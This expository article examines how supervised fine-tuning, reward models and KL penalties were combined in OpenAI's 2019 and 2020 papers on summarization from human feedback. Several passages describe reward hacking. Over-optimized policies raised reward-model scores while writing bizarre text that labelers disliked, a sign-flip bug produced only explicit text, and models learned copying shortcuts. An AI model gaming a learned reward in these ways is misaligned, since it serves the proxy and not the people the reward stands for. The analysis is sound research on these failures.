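# Supervised Fine-Tuning in OpenAI's First Human-Feedback Papers: Ziegler et al. 2019 and Stiennon et al. 2020

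## Imitation, preferences and the KL penalty

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text, and it writes by sampling one token at a time. A pretrained model has learned only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It can continue a news article fluently, but a developer who wants a summary of the article usually has to train the model further.

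Two OpenAI papers used human judgments to guide that further training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) covered four tasks, two of them summarization. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), by a team with many of the same members, covered only summarization and used much larger models. Both teams had to rely on people to judge summaries, because no formula captures what makes a summary good. People can help by writing summaries for a model to imitate or by saying which of several summaries they prefer.

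Both papers used imitation and preferences but combined them differently, and later accounts tend to blur the difference. For instance, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) credits Ziegler and colleagues with a pipeline that usually begins with imitation. Ziegler and colleagues' main summarization models had no imitation stage and learned directly from preferences.

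### The texts and the automatic score

The TL;DR dataset holds about three million Reddit posts, each with a short summary ("too long; didn't read") by its poster. The CNN/Daily Mail (CNN/DM) dataset pairs news articles with the highlights published with them. Because those highlights began as bullet points, the researchers asked their labelers to put less weight on how smoothly the sentences of a news summary read, according to the appendix of *Learning to summarize from human feedback*.

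Lead-3 is a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the text. ROUGE, the standard automatic metric, measures the word overlap between a summary and a human-written one. It is easy to compute but predicts human preferences rather poorly. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE matched their labelers' preferences on about 57% of pairs of summaries from their supervised models, and on about 50%, the level of chance, for summaries from a model trained on human feedback.

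### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest use of human-written summaries is to imitate them. For a post x with human-written summary y, supervised fine-tuning adjusts the pretrained model π to make this sum small:

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each term in the sum depends on the probability the model gives to the next token of the human-written summary, given the post and the preceding part of the summary. A token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, while one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. This is the same objective as in pretraining, applied to a narrower set of texts. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the 2020 system with open models in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, and their version of this stage was a single pass over 116,722 posts and their summaries.

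Stiennon and colleagues give several reasons why a model can do well on this loss and still summarize badly. One is that the loss does not distinguish important errors from trivial ones. Suppose the next word in the human-written summary is "brother", and the model gives it a probability of 0.6. The loss for that token is 0.51 whether the model assigns the remaining 0.4 to "sibling", which would be harmless, or to "boss", which would make the summary false.

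Another problem is that the loss rewards putting probability on every human-written summary, including the bad ones, which are common on Reddit. The researchers filtered the data heavily, keeping 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, partly because summaries under 16 tokens were usually poor. Their reward model later scored the discarded summaries clearly lower on average, though that is hardly an independent check. Filtering helps with bad examples, but even if every summary were flawless, the loss would still penalize "boss" as much as "sibling".

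The remaining problem appears only when the model generates text, because it then continues from tokens it sampled itself, whereas in training it predicts each token from text that a person wrote. One odd token can leave the model continuing from text unlike any in the training data, which leads to further errors. Beam search, which looks for a probable whole text instead of sampling token by token, often improves quality, but Stiennon and colleagues note that such methods can also cause repetition.

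### Learning a score from comparisons

A comparison asks less of people than a demonstration does. The labeler reads a post, looks at candidate summaries and picks the best. The researchers then train a reward model, a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for the whole summary. For a pair of summaries the loss is

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

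The function σ turns a difference in scores into a predicted probability of preference. If one summary scores one point higher than another, the predicted probability that people prefer it is 73%. The loss is then 0.31 if the labeler preferred it and 1.31 if the labeler chose the other. This is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) likens to the Elo ratings of chess players. Predicting a probability works better here than predicting a definite winner because the labels are noisy. On one set of pairs in the 2020 paper, the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

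Ziegler et al. showed labelers four candidates at a time to get more information from each reading of a post. Their loss is the negative logarithm of the ratio of e^r for the chosen summary to the sum of e^r over all four. With two candidates, it reduces to the formula above. Both papers omit the minus sign from their printed losses, and minimizing the printed expression would teach the reward model to score rejected summaries above preferred ones. The omission is a typo; Christiano et al. and Huang et al. both include the sign.

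Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on outputs of the initial language model. Stiennon and colleagues shifted them so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

Reinforcement learning then trains the summarizer, called a policy (a rule for choosing an output given an input), to score well. Both papers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The system draws a batch of summaries from the current policy, scores them, and makes the choices that led to better-than-expected scores more probable and the others less probable. It takes several small steps on each batch before drawing a new one, and a clipping rule removes the gain from changing any probability too much at once.

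### The penalty and the policy that maximizes it

Clipping limits the change within one batch, but many small steps add up. With the score as its only target, training would move the policy toward whatever the reward model happens to rate highest, including strange texts unlike anything the labelers judged. Both papers therefore subtract a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here ρ is the reference policy, a frozen language model, and β sets how large the penalty is for departing from it. A summary loses β points if π makes it e times (about 2.7 times) as probable as ρ does, and gains points if π makes it less probable than ρ does. The average penalty over the summaries that π writes is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from ρ, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The divergence is in nats when calculated with natural logarithms.

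Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, split the penalty into a log ρ term, which favors text that is probable under the reference policy, and a −log π term, which favors variety. The OpenAI papers give much the same reasons, and add that the penalty keeps the policy in the range where the reward model's scores are still valid. This last reason probably matters most for summaries. Stiennon and colleagues took the most probable token at every step in their final evaluations, which removes variety from the output, so variety can have helped mainly during training.

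The policy with the highest average penalized reward has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible summaries and makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting the formula for π* into the objective shows that the average of R under any policy π equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* gives the highest average. Ziegler and colleagues state the formula, Rafailov and colleagues built a training method without reinforcement learning on it, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents it as that method's key idea.

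Take a post with only three possible summaries:

| Summary | Probability under ρ | Reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

With β = 1, the weights are 0.70, 0.25 · e = 0.68 and 0.05 · e² = 0.37. Dividing each by their sum, 1.75, gives the fourth column. The average reward rises from 0.35 under the reference policy to 0.81, with a divergence of 0.25 nats. Halving β raises the average reward to 1.38 and the divergence to 1.11 nats.

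The papers used much smaller coefficients: 0.03 for TL;DR and 0.1 for CNN/DM in 2019, and 0.05 in the main runs of 2020. At 0.05, one extra point of reward multiplies a summary's relative probability by e²⁰, nearly 500 million. The reference policy can still offset this, because a summary's probability is the product of its token probabilities, and an average difference of half a nat per token across forty tokens yields the same factor.

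A summary with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but the choice of reference policy has large effects even when no probability is close to zero. If ρ had given the three summaries probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, with the same reward model and β still at 1, the optimum would have been 0.04, 0.17 and 0.78. C's probability would have been 0.78 instead of 0.21.

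Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with ρ as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. On that reading, a supervised stage before reinforcement learning changes the prior. They point out that without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the top-scoring output, even if the reward perfectly measured what people want. They acknowledge in a footnote that this is less clearly a problem in summarization, where a reader may want only the best summary, but they still see uses for the full distribution.

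Ziegler and colleagues measured how close training comes to the optimum on a task where a sentiment classifier replaced the human judge, so they knew the true reward. They estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from ρ and reweighting them. After two million training continuations, the number in their main experiments, PPO still fell well short, and longer training closed most of the gap. So the model from which training starts can matter too, although it does not appear in the formula. In both papers, the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, so the reference policy's effect as the starting point is hard to separate from its effect as the reference.

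### Where the parts came from

The penalty came from work on music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network to continue existing melodies and froze a copy of it. They then trained another copy to follow rules of music theory, penalizing it for diverging from the frozen one. They doubted that hand-made rules fully described good music, and earlier methods let reinforcement learning overwrite what a network had learned from data. They also tried the method on strings that encode molecules. By 2019 Jaques and colleagues had moved to chatbots, computing rewards from users' reactions, such as the sentiment of their replies and the length of the conversation.

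The method of learning from comparisons came from work on games and simulated robots. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and trained a reward model on their choices. They wanted a method for tasks where people can recognize good behavior but might not be able to demonstrate it. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

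Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, reintroduced imitation alongside learning from preferences. They first trained the policy to copy an expert's play, then kept the expert's moves in the training data throughout, with a loss term that held the value of those moves above the alternatives by a margin. In some runs they also automatically labeled the expert's clips as preferred to clips of the agent's early play. The combined method beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, preferences without demonstrations led to no progress, while in Enduro, where the expert played rather poorly, the demonstrations hurt performance. Most of the preference labels came from the game score, not from people, so the experiments are better evidence of how the two signals combine than of human judgment.

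In *Sequence Tutor*, the frozen model was the one trained on the melodies. A developer with a pretrained language model and a set of human-written summaries can freeze either the pretrained model or a copy fine-tuned on the summaries. Ziegler and colleagues penalized their main summarizers for diverging from the pretrained model, while Stiennon and colleagues penalized theirs for diverging from the fine-tuned one.

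## Ziegler et al. 2019: supervised training as one option among several

Ziegler and colleagues built all their systems on the pretrained 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and used supervised training in three ways. For two tasks about writing style, they trained the model on books before collecting any human feedback. For summarization, they trained it on human-written summaries to get a baseline to compare with their main models, and they also tried that baseline as the starting point for one more summarizer.

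### Style tasks: a first stage on books

In the style tasks, the model continued excerpts from BookCorpus, a collection of books, mostly novels. The excerpts were 32 to 64 tokens long, and the continuations were 24 tokens long. Labelers saw four continuations of each excerpt and picked the most "positive and happy" one for the sentiment task or the most "vividly descriptive" for the descriptiveness task.

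Before training on human feedback, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on BookCorpus with the ordinary next-token loss. This was supervised fine-tuning only in a loose sense. The books were the right kind of text, but nobody had selected happy or descriptive passages from them, so the model learned the style of novels without seeing demonstrations of the task itself.

The BookCorpus model was the starting point for reinforcement learning, the reference policy, and the baseline called "zero-shot" in the results. "Zero-shot" usually means a model with no further training, and the accompanying blog post, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), describes the baseline as base GPT-2. In the paper, however, ρ denotes both the zero-shot policy and a language model trained on BookCorpus.

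Policies trained with 5,000 comparisons beat this baseline on 88% of excerpts for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Three labelers voted on each of 1,024 excerpts. Policies trained with 20,000 comparisons did little better, winning 52% and 53% of the time against those trained with 5,000.

Ziegler and colleagues also report a 77% win over "fine-tuning to a supervised sentiment network". Both policies learned by reinforcement learning, but the losing policy's reward came from a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The result therefore shows that human judgments made a better reward than the classifier did, although a reader could mistake it for a win over imitation. The style experiments include no model trained to imitate happy or descriptive writing.

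In these tasks, the researchers adjusted β during training to hold the divergence from the BookCorpus model near a target, 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness. With a fixed β, runs that differed only in random seed could end at quite different divergences. A controller raised β by up to 2% per step when the divergence was above the target and lowered it by up to 2% when below. At 10 nats, the policy gives its own continuations about 22,000 times the probability that the BookCorpus model gives them (as a geometric average), or about 1.5 times per token. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that developers have since gone back to a small fixed β or, in many recipes for training reasoning models, dropped the penalty.

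The penalty helped define the style tasks, because labelers judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic. They tested removing it with the sentiment classifier supplying the reward. The samples they print for three different excerpts all read "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and the policy's average score corresponded to a 99.97% probability of being positive. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for variety produced more varied gibberish. The policy needed the pull toward the reference policy, which the BookCorpus stage had shaped, to keep its text readable.

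A bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the policy was trained to produce the text labelers liked least while still writing natural language. Labelers were instructed to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the excerpt.

It is unclear how much the BookCorpus stage contributed, because the paper has no run without it. Huang and colleagues reproduced the style tasks using vwxyzjn's *lm-human-preference-details* code. Their runs started from a plain pretrained GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and the learning curves nearly matched those from OpenAI's released code. The reward can evidently rise without a first stage on books, at least in a small model. The reproduction compared training metrics rather than human judgments, so it doesn't show whether people would like the continuations as much.

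### Summarization from the pretrained model

For their main summarizers, the researchers skipped supervised training. They gave the pretrained GPT-2 a post or article of up to 500 tokens, added "TL;DR:" and had it generate up to 75 tokens. This cue is enough to get a rough summary from GPT-2, and labelers began by comparing these summaries.

The policy and the reward model both started from the pretrained model, which was also the reference policy, and β stayed fixed during training. The preference-only models used the posts and articles from the datasets but never the human-written summaries.

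The main versions learned from 60,000 four-way comparisons. Labelers kept judging new summaries as the policy changed, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times along the way. They call this online collection. When they instead collected all the comparisons from the pretrained model's summaries, the resulting policy lost to the online one on 64% of TL;DR posts and 65% of CNN/DM articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for TL;DR.)

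The researchers trained the supervised baseline by fine-tuning the same pretrained model for one pass over each training set. They held back 30,000 TL;DR examples for validation. They tried eight initial learning rates between 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁴, let the rate decay to zero, and found that a dropout rate of 0.1 worked best (dropout switches off random parts of a network during training). They kept the model with the lowest validation loss.

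The baseline had one clear advantage, since it learned from far more than 60,000 summaries, but some of those summaries were very poor. The paper's appendix includes a long, heartfelt post about the singer Emma Blackery, whose author summarized it as "Emma music gud yes very love magic".

The combined model started from the supervised model and was then trained on preferences using 60,000 comparisons. The paper does not specify the combined model's reference policy, which affects how to interpret the results. If the reference was the pretrained model, the combined and preference-only models had the same optimum under any given reward model, and differences between them would have come from their starting points and the summaries that labelers compared. If the reference was the supervised model, the combined model would have had a different optimum.

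The supervised model is more likely than the pretrained model to be the combined summarizer's reference policy, but the evidence is inconclusive. In the general method that Ziegler and colleagues describe, the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy. Huang and colleagues found the same in the released code, where the two models assign identical probabilities at the start and the penalty is zero, but they reproduced only the style tasks. The instructions for the released code, OpenAI's *lm-human-preferences*, cover training reward models and fine-tuning against them, but not the combined summarizer. However, the paper's introduction describes the penalty as keeping the policy close to the pretrained model.

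### ROUGE against the labelers

The researchers scored all the summarizers with ROUGE, averaging the versions that measure overlap in single words, word pairs and longest common subsequences. For the human comparisons, they drew 1,024 texts from each test set and had three labelers vote on each pair of summaries. The last two columns of the table show how often the preference-only model and lead-3 beat the summaries in each row, first on TL;DR and then on CNN/DM.

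| Summaries | ROUGE, TL;DR | ROUGE, CNN/DM | Beaten by preference-only | Beaten by lead-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 10.6 | 20.6 | 96%, 91% | – |
| Supervised | 11.9 | 31.1 | 97%, 80% | 97%, 89% |
| Preference-only | 11.2 | 28.7 | – | 55%, 60% |
| Combined | 12.5 | 31.6 | 80%, 74% | 75%, 85% |
| Lead-3 | 11.8 | 31.6 | 45%, 40% | – |
| Human-written | – | – | 96%, 84% | 97%, 89% |

The supervised model had higher ROUGE scores than the preference-only model on both datasets. The model trained with both methods scored highest, though it beat the lead-3 baseline by only 0.05 points on CNN/DM.

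Labelers ranked the models in the reverse order. They preferred the preference-only model to the supervised one by 97 to 3 on TL;DR and 80 to 20 on CNN/DM, and to the combined model by 80 to 20 on TL;DR and 74 to 26 on CNN/DM. They liked lead-3, which involves no learning, even more. They also chose the preference-only model's summaries over the human-written ones 96% of the time on TL;DR and 84% on CNN/DM, which Ziegler and colleagues found worrisome.

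The researchers report no direct human comparison between the combined and supervised models, although that would be the best test of what human feedback adds after imitation. The result can be estimated from how each model did against lead-3. On TL;DR, people preferred lead-3 to the supervised model by 97 to 3 and to the combined model by 75 to 25. Under the Bradley–Terry model, dividing the first odds by the second gives the odds that the combined model beats the supervised one, about 11 to 1, or a 92% chance. The same calculation for CNN/DM gives 59%. Using the preference-only model instead of lead-3 as the common opponent gives estimates of 89% for TL;DR and 58% for CNN/DM.

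Adding human feedback after imitation seems to have made labelers like the summaries much more on TL;DR but only slightly more on CNN/DM. These figures are rough because they assume that labelers ranked everything on a single scale, and because results varied considerably between training runs, which were too expensive to repeat often with human labelers. On TL;DR, a model trained with 30,000 comparisons beat the one trained with 60,000 on 60% of posts, which is hard to explain except as noise.

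### Copying, accuracy and what labelers rewarded

The preference-only models had mostly learned to copy. The table below shows the copying rates, calculated from figures that OpenAI published, and the results of an accuracy check. For the check, the researchers themselves read summaries of 30 texts from each dataset and counted a summary as accurate if the text supported every statement in it.

| Summaries | Sentences copied, TL;DR | Sentences copied, CNN/DM | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, CNN/DM |
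|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Preference-only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Combined | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Human-written | 1% | 3% | – | – |

The summaries of the post about Emma Blackery illustrate these numbers. The poster admires and envies her ability, and separately has no idea why her music is so moving. The supervised model merged these two statements into "I'm jealous of Emma Blackery's music and I have no clue why." The combined model wrote several sentences, including one expressing a wish to listen to her all the time, which is not in the post. The preference-only model skipped the chatty opening line and copied the next four sentences almost word for word.

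Ziegler and colleagues call these models "smart copiers" because they typically skipped the opening of the text. The preference-only model began its summary with the first three words of the text for 28% of all TL;DR posts, but for only 0.2% of posts that opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". The pretrained model almost never copied such openings either, so training with the reward model may have taught the policy to copy but not where to start.

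The accuracy gap between the preference-only and supervised models is too large to be chance on TL;DR and fairly convincing on CNN/DM. The combined model beat the supervised one by three summaries on TL;DR and one on CNN/DM, which could easily be luck with 30 texts. Adding human feedback after supervised training may have made the summaries more appealing to labelers without making them noticeably more accurate.

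Ziegler and colleagues first suggest that the main models copied so much because copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Labelers had instructions to mark down false statements but none to mark down copying. The pretrained model sometimes copied sentences, and those sentences were usually true. If labelers favored summaries with copied sentences for their accuracy, training would have made copying more common.

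This could explain why labelers disliked the supervised model, whose summaries were often false. It does not explain why they also rejected the human-written summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the main message. The researchers' other explanation is that labelers rewarded copying itself. Checking whether a summary is copied takes little time, and OpenAI describes the shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it". The CNN/DM results are the better evidence for this, because a labeler could have good reasons to reject a Reddit poster's own summary. Both explanations may be right, since labelers may have started out caring about accuracy and ended up using copying as a quick substitute for it.

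Other figures suggest that the labelers and the researchers wanted different things. When picking the best of four TL;DR summaries, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, where chance would give 25%. A researcher and a hired labeler agreed only 46% of the time according to the main text, or 38% according to an appendix table, which gives 46% as the agreement between two labelers. All the summaries in this check came from the pretrained model, so it shows a general difference in judgment rather than a dispute over copying.

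Online collection made drops in label quality harder to catch. Labels had to come back within about half an hour, and the researchers often noticed the problem only after a training run had ended. They planned to collect labels in batches from then on, and Stiennon et al. supervised their labelers much more closely.

A rule about length may also have hurt the supervised model. The researchers showed labelers only model summaries with a line break between tokens 55 and 75, and cut each summary off at that break. Preference training gave a fixed low score to summaries that broke this rule, while supervised training taught the model to match the length of human-written summaries. The paper reports no measurement of this effect.

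The 97-to-3 result is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can fit a policy to its labelers' choices. It is much weaker evidence that human feedback produces better summaries than imitation does, because labelers from the same pool supplied both the training data and the final judgments. The preference-only model did better on the accuracy check, which does not depend on those labelers, but copying the first three sentences would be about as truthful and require no training. The smart copying may also be hard to reproduce. When Huang and colleagues tried summarization with the released code, which OpenAI had tested only on the smallest GPT-2, the reward rose but they struggled to get the same behavior.

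### Credit for the three-stage recipe

Later papers often attribute a different procedure to Ziegler et al. (2019). For example, Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, present the standard pipeline "as outlined in" that paper. In their account, a developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on high-quality examples of the task, asks people to compare pairs of its outputs, trains a reward model initialized from the supervised model, and then runs reinforcement learning with the supervised model as the reference policy.

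The main summarization models in Ziegler et al. 2019 match only the general outline of the steps used later. Labelers compared sets of four summaries, none of which came from a supervised model, and the pretrained model served as both the starting point for the reward model and the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues give the 2019 paper similar credit and also cite it specifically for building the reward model on the supervised model.

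The mistake is understandable. The style tasks had a supervised stage before the human feedback, though it used novels rather than demonstrations. The combined summarizer went through all three stages, but it was a side experiment, and labelers preferred the model trained without imitation.

Other authors credit later papers for the three steps. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents them as the recipe of InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) credits both the InstructGPT paper and the 2020 summarization paper, and notes that either the supervised model or the pretrained one can serve as the reference policy.

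## Stiennon et al. 2020: every network starts from the supervised model

The three-stage recipe that later papers credit to Ziegler and colleagues fits what Stiennon and colleagues did a year later. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on human-written summaries and built every other network in the project from that fine-tuned model. OpenAI's blog post about the work lists this fine-tuning as the first of four steps. The paper describes a three-step loop (collect comparisons, train a reward model, train a policy) that begins with an already fine-tuned model.

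The researchers ran the loop messily, training new models as labels came in. Their appendix lists six supervised models, six reward models and six policies trained by reinforcement learning, so "the supervised model" is shorthand for a series of similar models.

### Training on human-written summaries

The pretrained models resembled GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI introduced the same year. They had 1.3, 3, 6.7 or 13 billion parameters and were trained on 200 to 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. Only the 1.3- and 6.7-billion-parameter models were later trained with reinforcement learning.

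To prepare the TL;DR data, the researchers removed nearly 20,000 duplicate posts, kept only forums that a general reader could follow, and dropped posts longer than 512 tokens, which left 287,790 posts. They then removed posts whose summaries were too profane, opened with a word such as "Edit", or fell outside the range of 24 to 48 tokens. This left 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships. The researchers limited summary length partly because the trained policies tended to write close to the upper limit, and they wanted enough human-written summaries of similar length for a fair comparison.

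Supervised fine-tuning was brief, with a single pass through the training posts in batches of 128. With about 5% of the posts held out, that comes to a little over 900 updates. The researchers tried at least seven learning rates for each model. They also stored the supervised models' weights at lower numerical precision than those of the reinforcement-learning models, and forgot to correct for this in the human evaluations. They estimated that this mistake hurt the supervised models' performance less than a 20% increase in model size would have helped it.

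### What labelers compared

The first summaries that labelers judged came from a supervised model with 750 million parameters, smaller than any in the final results. The first reward model was trained on 5,404 comparisons of these summaries with human-written ones and 5,386 comparisons of these summaries with each other.

Later batches added summaries from newer supervised models and from policies optimized against earlier reward models. The counts in the appendix add up to about 64,700 comparisons for the final reward models. In 63% of them, both summaries were either human-written or ordinary samples from a supervised model. Another 14% included a summary that a reward model had picked from several supervised samples. The remaining 23% included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. So most of what the reward models learned about machine-written summaries came from text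 that a supervised model had produced.

After problems with labels in 2019, the researchers collected comparisons in large batches between training runs. Before seeing the post, a labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The labeler then read the post and marked a preference on a nine-point scale. On pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

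The supervised model also helped the researchers watch for drift in the labelers' standards. Most batches included some comparisons between its summaries and human-written ones. A change in how often labelers preferred the model's summaries would probably have meant that their criteria had changed, but the rate stayed roughly constant, within noise. The check took little extra work and ran through most of the project, though it could miss a change in taste that affected both kinds of summary equally.

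### The reward model and the value function

Each reward model began as a copy of a supervised model, with a new final layer set to random initial values. The researchers trained it for one pass over the comparisons in batches of 64. Because the initial values and the data order affected the result, they repeated the training with three to ten random seeds and kept the version that best predicted held-out preferences.

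PPO also needs a value function, a network that estimates the reward the policy will eventually receive for a partly written summary. Without it, the algorithm would have only one score for the whole summary and little indication of which tokens had helped. The researchers initialized the value function with the reward model's parameters, so it too was derived from a supervised model.

In Ziegler et al. 2019, the policy and the value function shared a network. Stiennon and colleagues separated them because early updates to the value function could damage what the policy had already learned. In a direct comparison, separate networks reached a clearly higher reward, though they needed more memory.

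### Reinforcement learning and the distance from the supervised model

The policy started as a copy of the supervised model, and a frozen copy served as the reference policy. In each episode, the policy summarized one post and the reward model scored the summary. This training didn't need human-written summaries, so the researchers could use the larger set of 287,790 posts, including those whose own summaries they had thrown out. Training ran for a million episodes, or between three and four passes through the posts, and took about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

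The appendix gives the KL divergence of each policy from its supervised model at the end of training. Multiplying it by β gives the average penalty in units of reward.

| Policy size | Reward model | β | Distance from supervised model (nats) | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | First | 0.35 | 1.8 | 0.63 |
| 1.3B | Third | 0.10 | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| 1.3B | Third | 0.07 | 9.4 | 0.66 |
| 1.3B | Third | 0.05 | 19.0 | 0.95 |
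| 1.3B | Final | 0.05 | 18.0 | 0.90 |
| 6.7B | Final | 0.05 | 14.0 | 0.70 |

The last two rows show the policies behind the paper's main results. At 18 nats, the natural log probability of a sampled summary is on average 18 higher under the new policy than under the supervised model, which corresponds to a factor of about 66 million in probability. Over 40 tokens, that is a factor of about 1.6 per token, close to the figure for the 2019 sentiment policy.

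Moving 18 nats from the supervised model incurs a penalty of 0.9, so the policy must raise its average score by more than that to increase its total reward. According to the reward model, people have a 71% chance of preferring a summary that scores 0.9 higher than another. The penalty therefore let the policy move far from the supervised model if the reward model predicted a substantial improvement.

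The three runs against the third reward model differed in β. Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the distance fivefold, so a developer who sets β is choosing how much of the supervised model's behavior to keep.

### Too much optimization

To find out how far a policy could safely move from the supervised model, the researchers trained policies against the third reward model with different values of β and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Policies that moved a little improved. With further optimization, the reward model predicted stronger preferences for the policies' summaries, while labelers liked them less. Eventually the predictions were anti-correlated with the labelers' choices.

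The paper includes samples from a policy 250 nats from the supervised model. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wonders whether he is too old to take up gymnastics, the policy wrote a summary that begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends with a plea for help. Its summary of a post about someone watching Netflix at work also contains the misspelled phrase "stubbornly postponees". The researchers note that these summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts. The reward model had evidently learned something real about content, but it also gave high scores to a bizarre style that labelers had never had a chance to reject.

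The penalty is meant to limit this danger. Distance from the supervised model is a sensible warning sign partly because the training data included many comparisons near that model and few far from it. About 4,700 of the final reward models' comparisons included a summary from the earlier policy at 19.0 nats, which gave those reward models some protection at the distances the final policies reached. That protection wasn't guaranteed, because two policies can be equally far from the supervised model and still write very differently.

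The reward model's score kept rising after quality had begun to fall, so the researchers could tell when to stop optimizing only from new human judgments. OpenAI reports that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of human-written ones.

### Picking the best of N supervised summaries

The researchers also tried best-of-N sampling, which leaves the supervised model unchanged. It draws N summaries of a post from that model, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one.

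The divergence of best-of-N from the model that supplies the samples has a simple formula. Rank every summary the model might write for a post by its score, and let u be the fraction that score lower than a given summary. For one random sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N samples, u has density N·uᴺ⁻¹, since any of the N samples could win and the other N − 1 must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the winning summaries:

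KL = log N + (N − 1) · E[log u] = log N − (N − 1)/N

The last step holds because log u averages −1/N for the winner. The formula assumes no ties. The distance is 1.2 nats for N = 8, 3.2 for N = 64 and 5.2 for N = 512. It grows so slowly that reaching 18 nats would take about 180 million samples per post.

Stiennon and colleagues found that when best-of-N and PPO policies had the same average reward, labelers judged their summaries similar in quality, but the PPO policies were farther from the supervised model. The policy π* that maximizes the penalized reward has the highest average reward possible at its distance, so a PPO policy that is farther away than best-of-N at the same reward cannot be optimal. Some of the PPO policy's 18 nats of distance probably came from changes that did not increase the reward.

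The comparison of distances is approximate. For the best-of-N policies listed in the appendix, the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes probable tokens even more probable. The formula gives the distance from this sharpened version of the supervised model, and the distance from the original is probably larger.

Best-of-N also let the researchers test a scoring method without reinforcement learning. They drew up to 2,048 summaries per post and selected one using either ROUGE or a reward model. Selection by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner and peaked at a much lower quality. Best-of-N takes a lot of computation in everyday use because it requires generating and scoring N summaries for every new post, whereas most of PPO's computation happens once, in training.

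### What the paper leaves unmeasured

All six policies trained by reinforcement learning started from a supervised model. The paper reports no run that started from the pretrained model, and none that started from one of these two models and used the other as the reference policy. The paper therefore cannot show how much the supervised stage contributed to the final summaries, or whether that stage helped mainly by providing the starting point, the reference policy or the basis of the reward model.

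There are good reasons to expect some benefit from starting with the supervised model. To get summaries from the pretrained models, the researchers filled prompts of up to 1,999 tokens with example posts and summaries. The supervised models needed only the post, in a prompt of at most 512 tokens, and had already learned roughly how long a summary should be. Reinforcement learning from the pretrained model would have had to use much longer prompts or also teach the task.

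The 2019 results cannot show what the supervised start contributed in 2020, even though labelers in 2019 preferred the summarizer trained without imitation. The researchers also changed the model size, data filtering, labeler training and value function design between the two papers. For example, unlike some 2019 policies, the 2020 policies did not copy nearly all their text. The supervised start may have steered them away from copying, and the combined model of 2019 fits that explanation because it also copied little. But the 2020 labelers also had much closer guidance, and may have stopped rewarding copied sentences.

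### The two roles in 2025 and 2026

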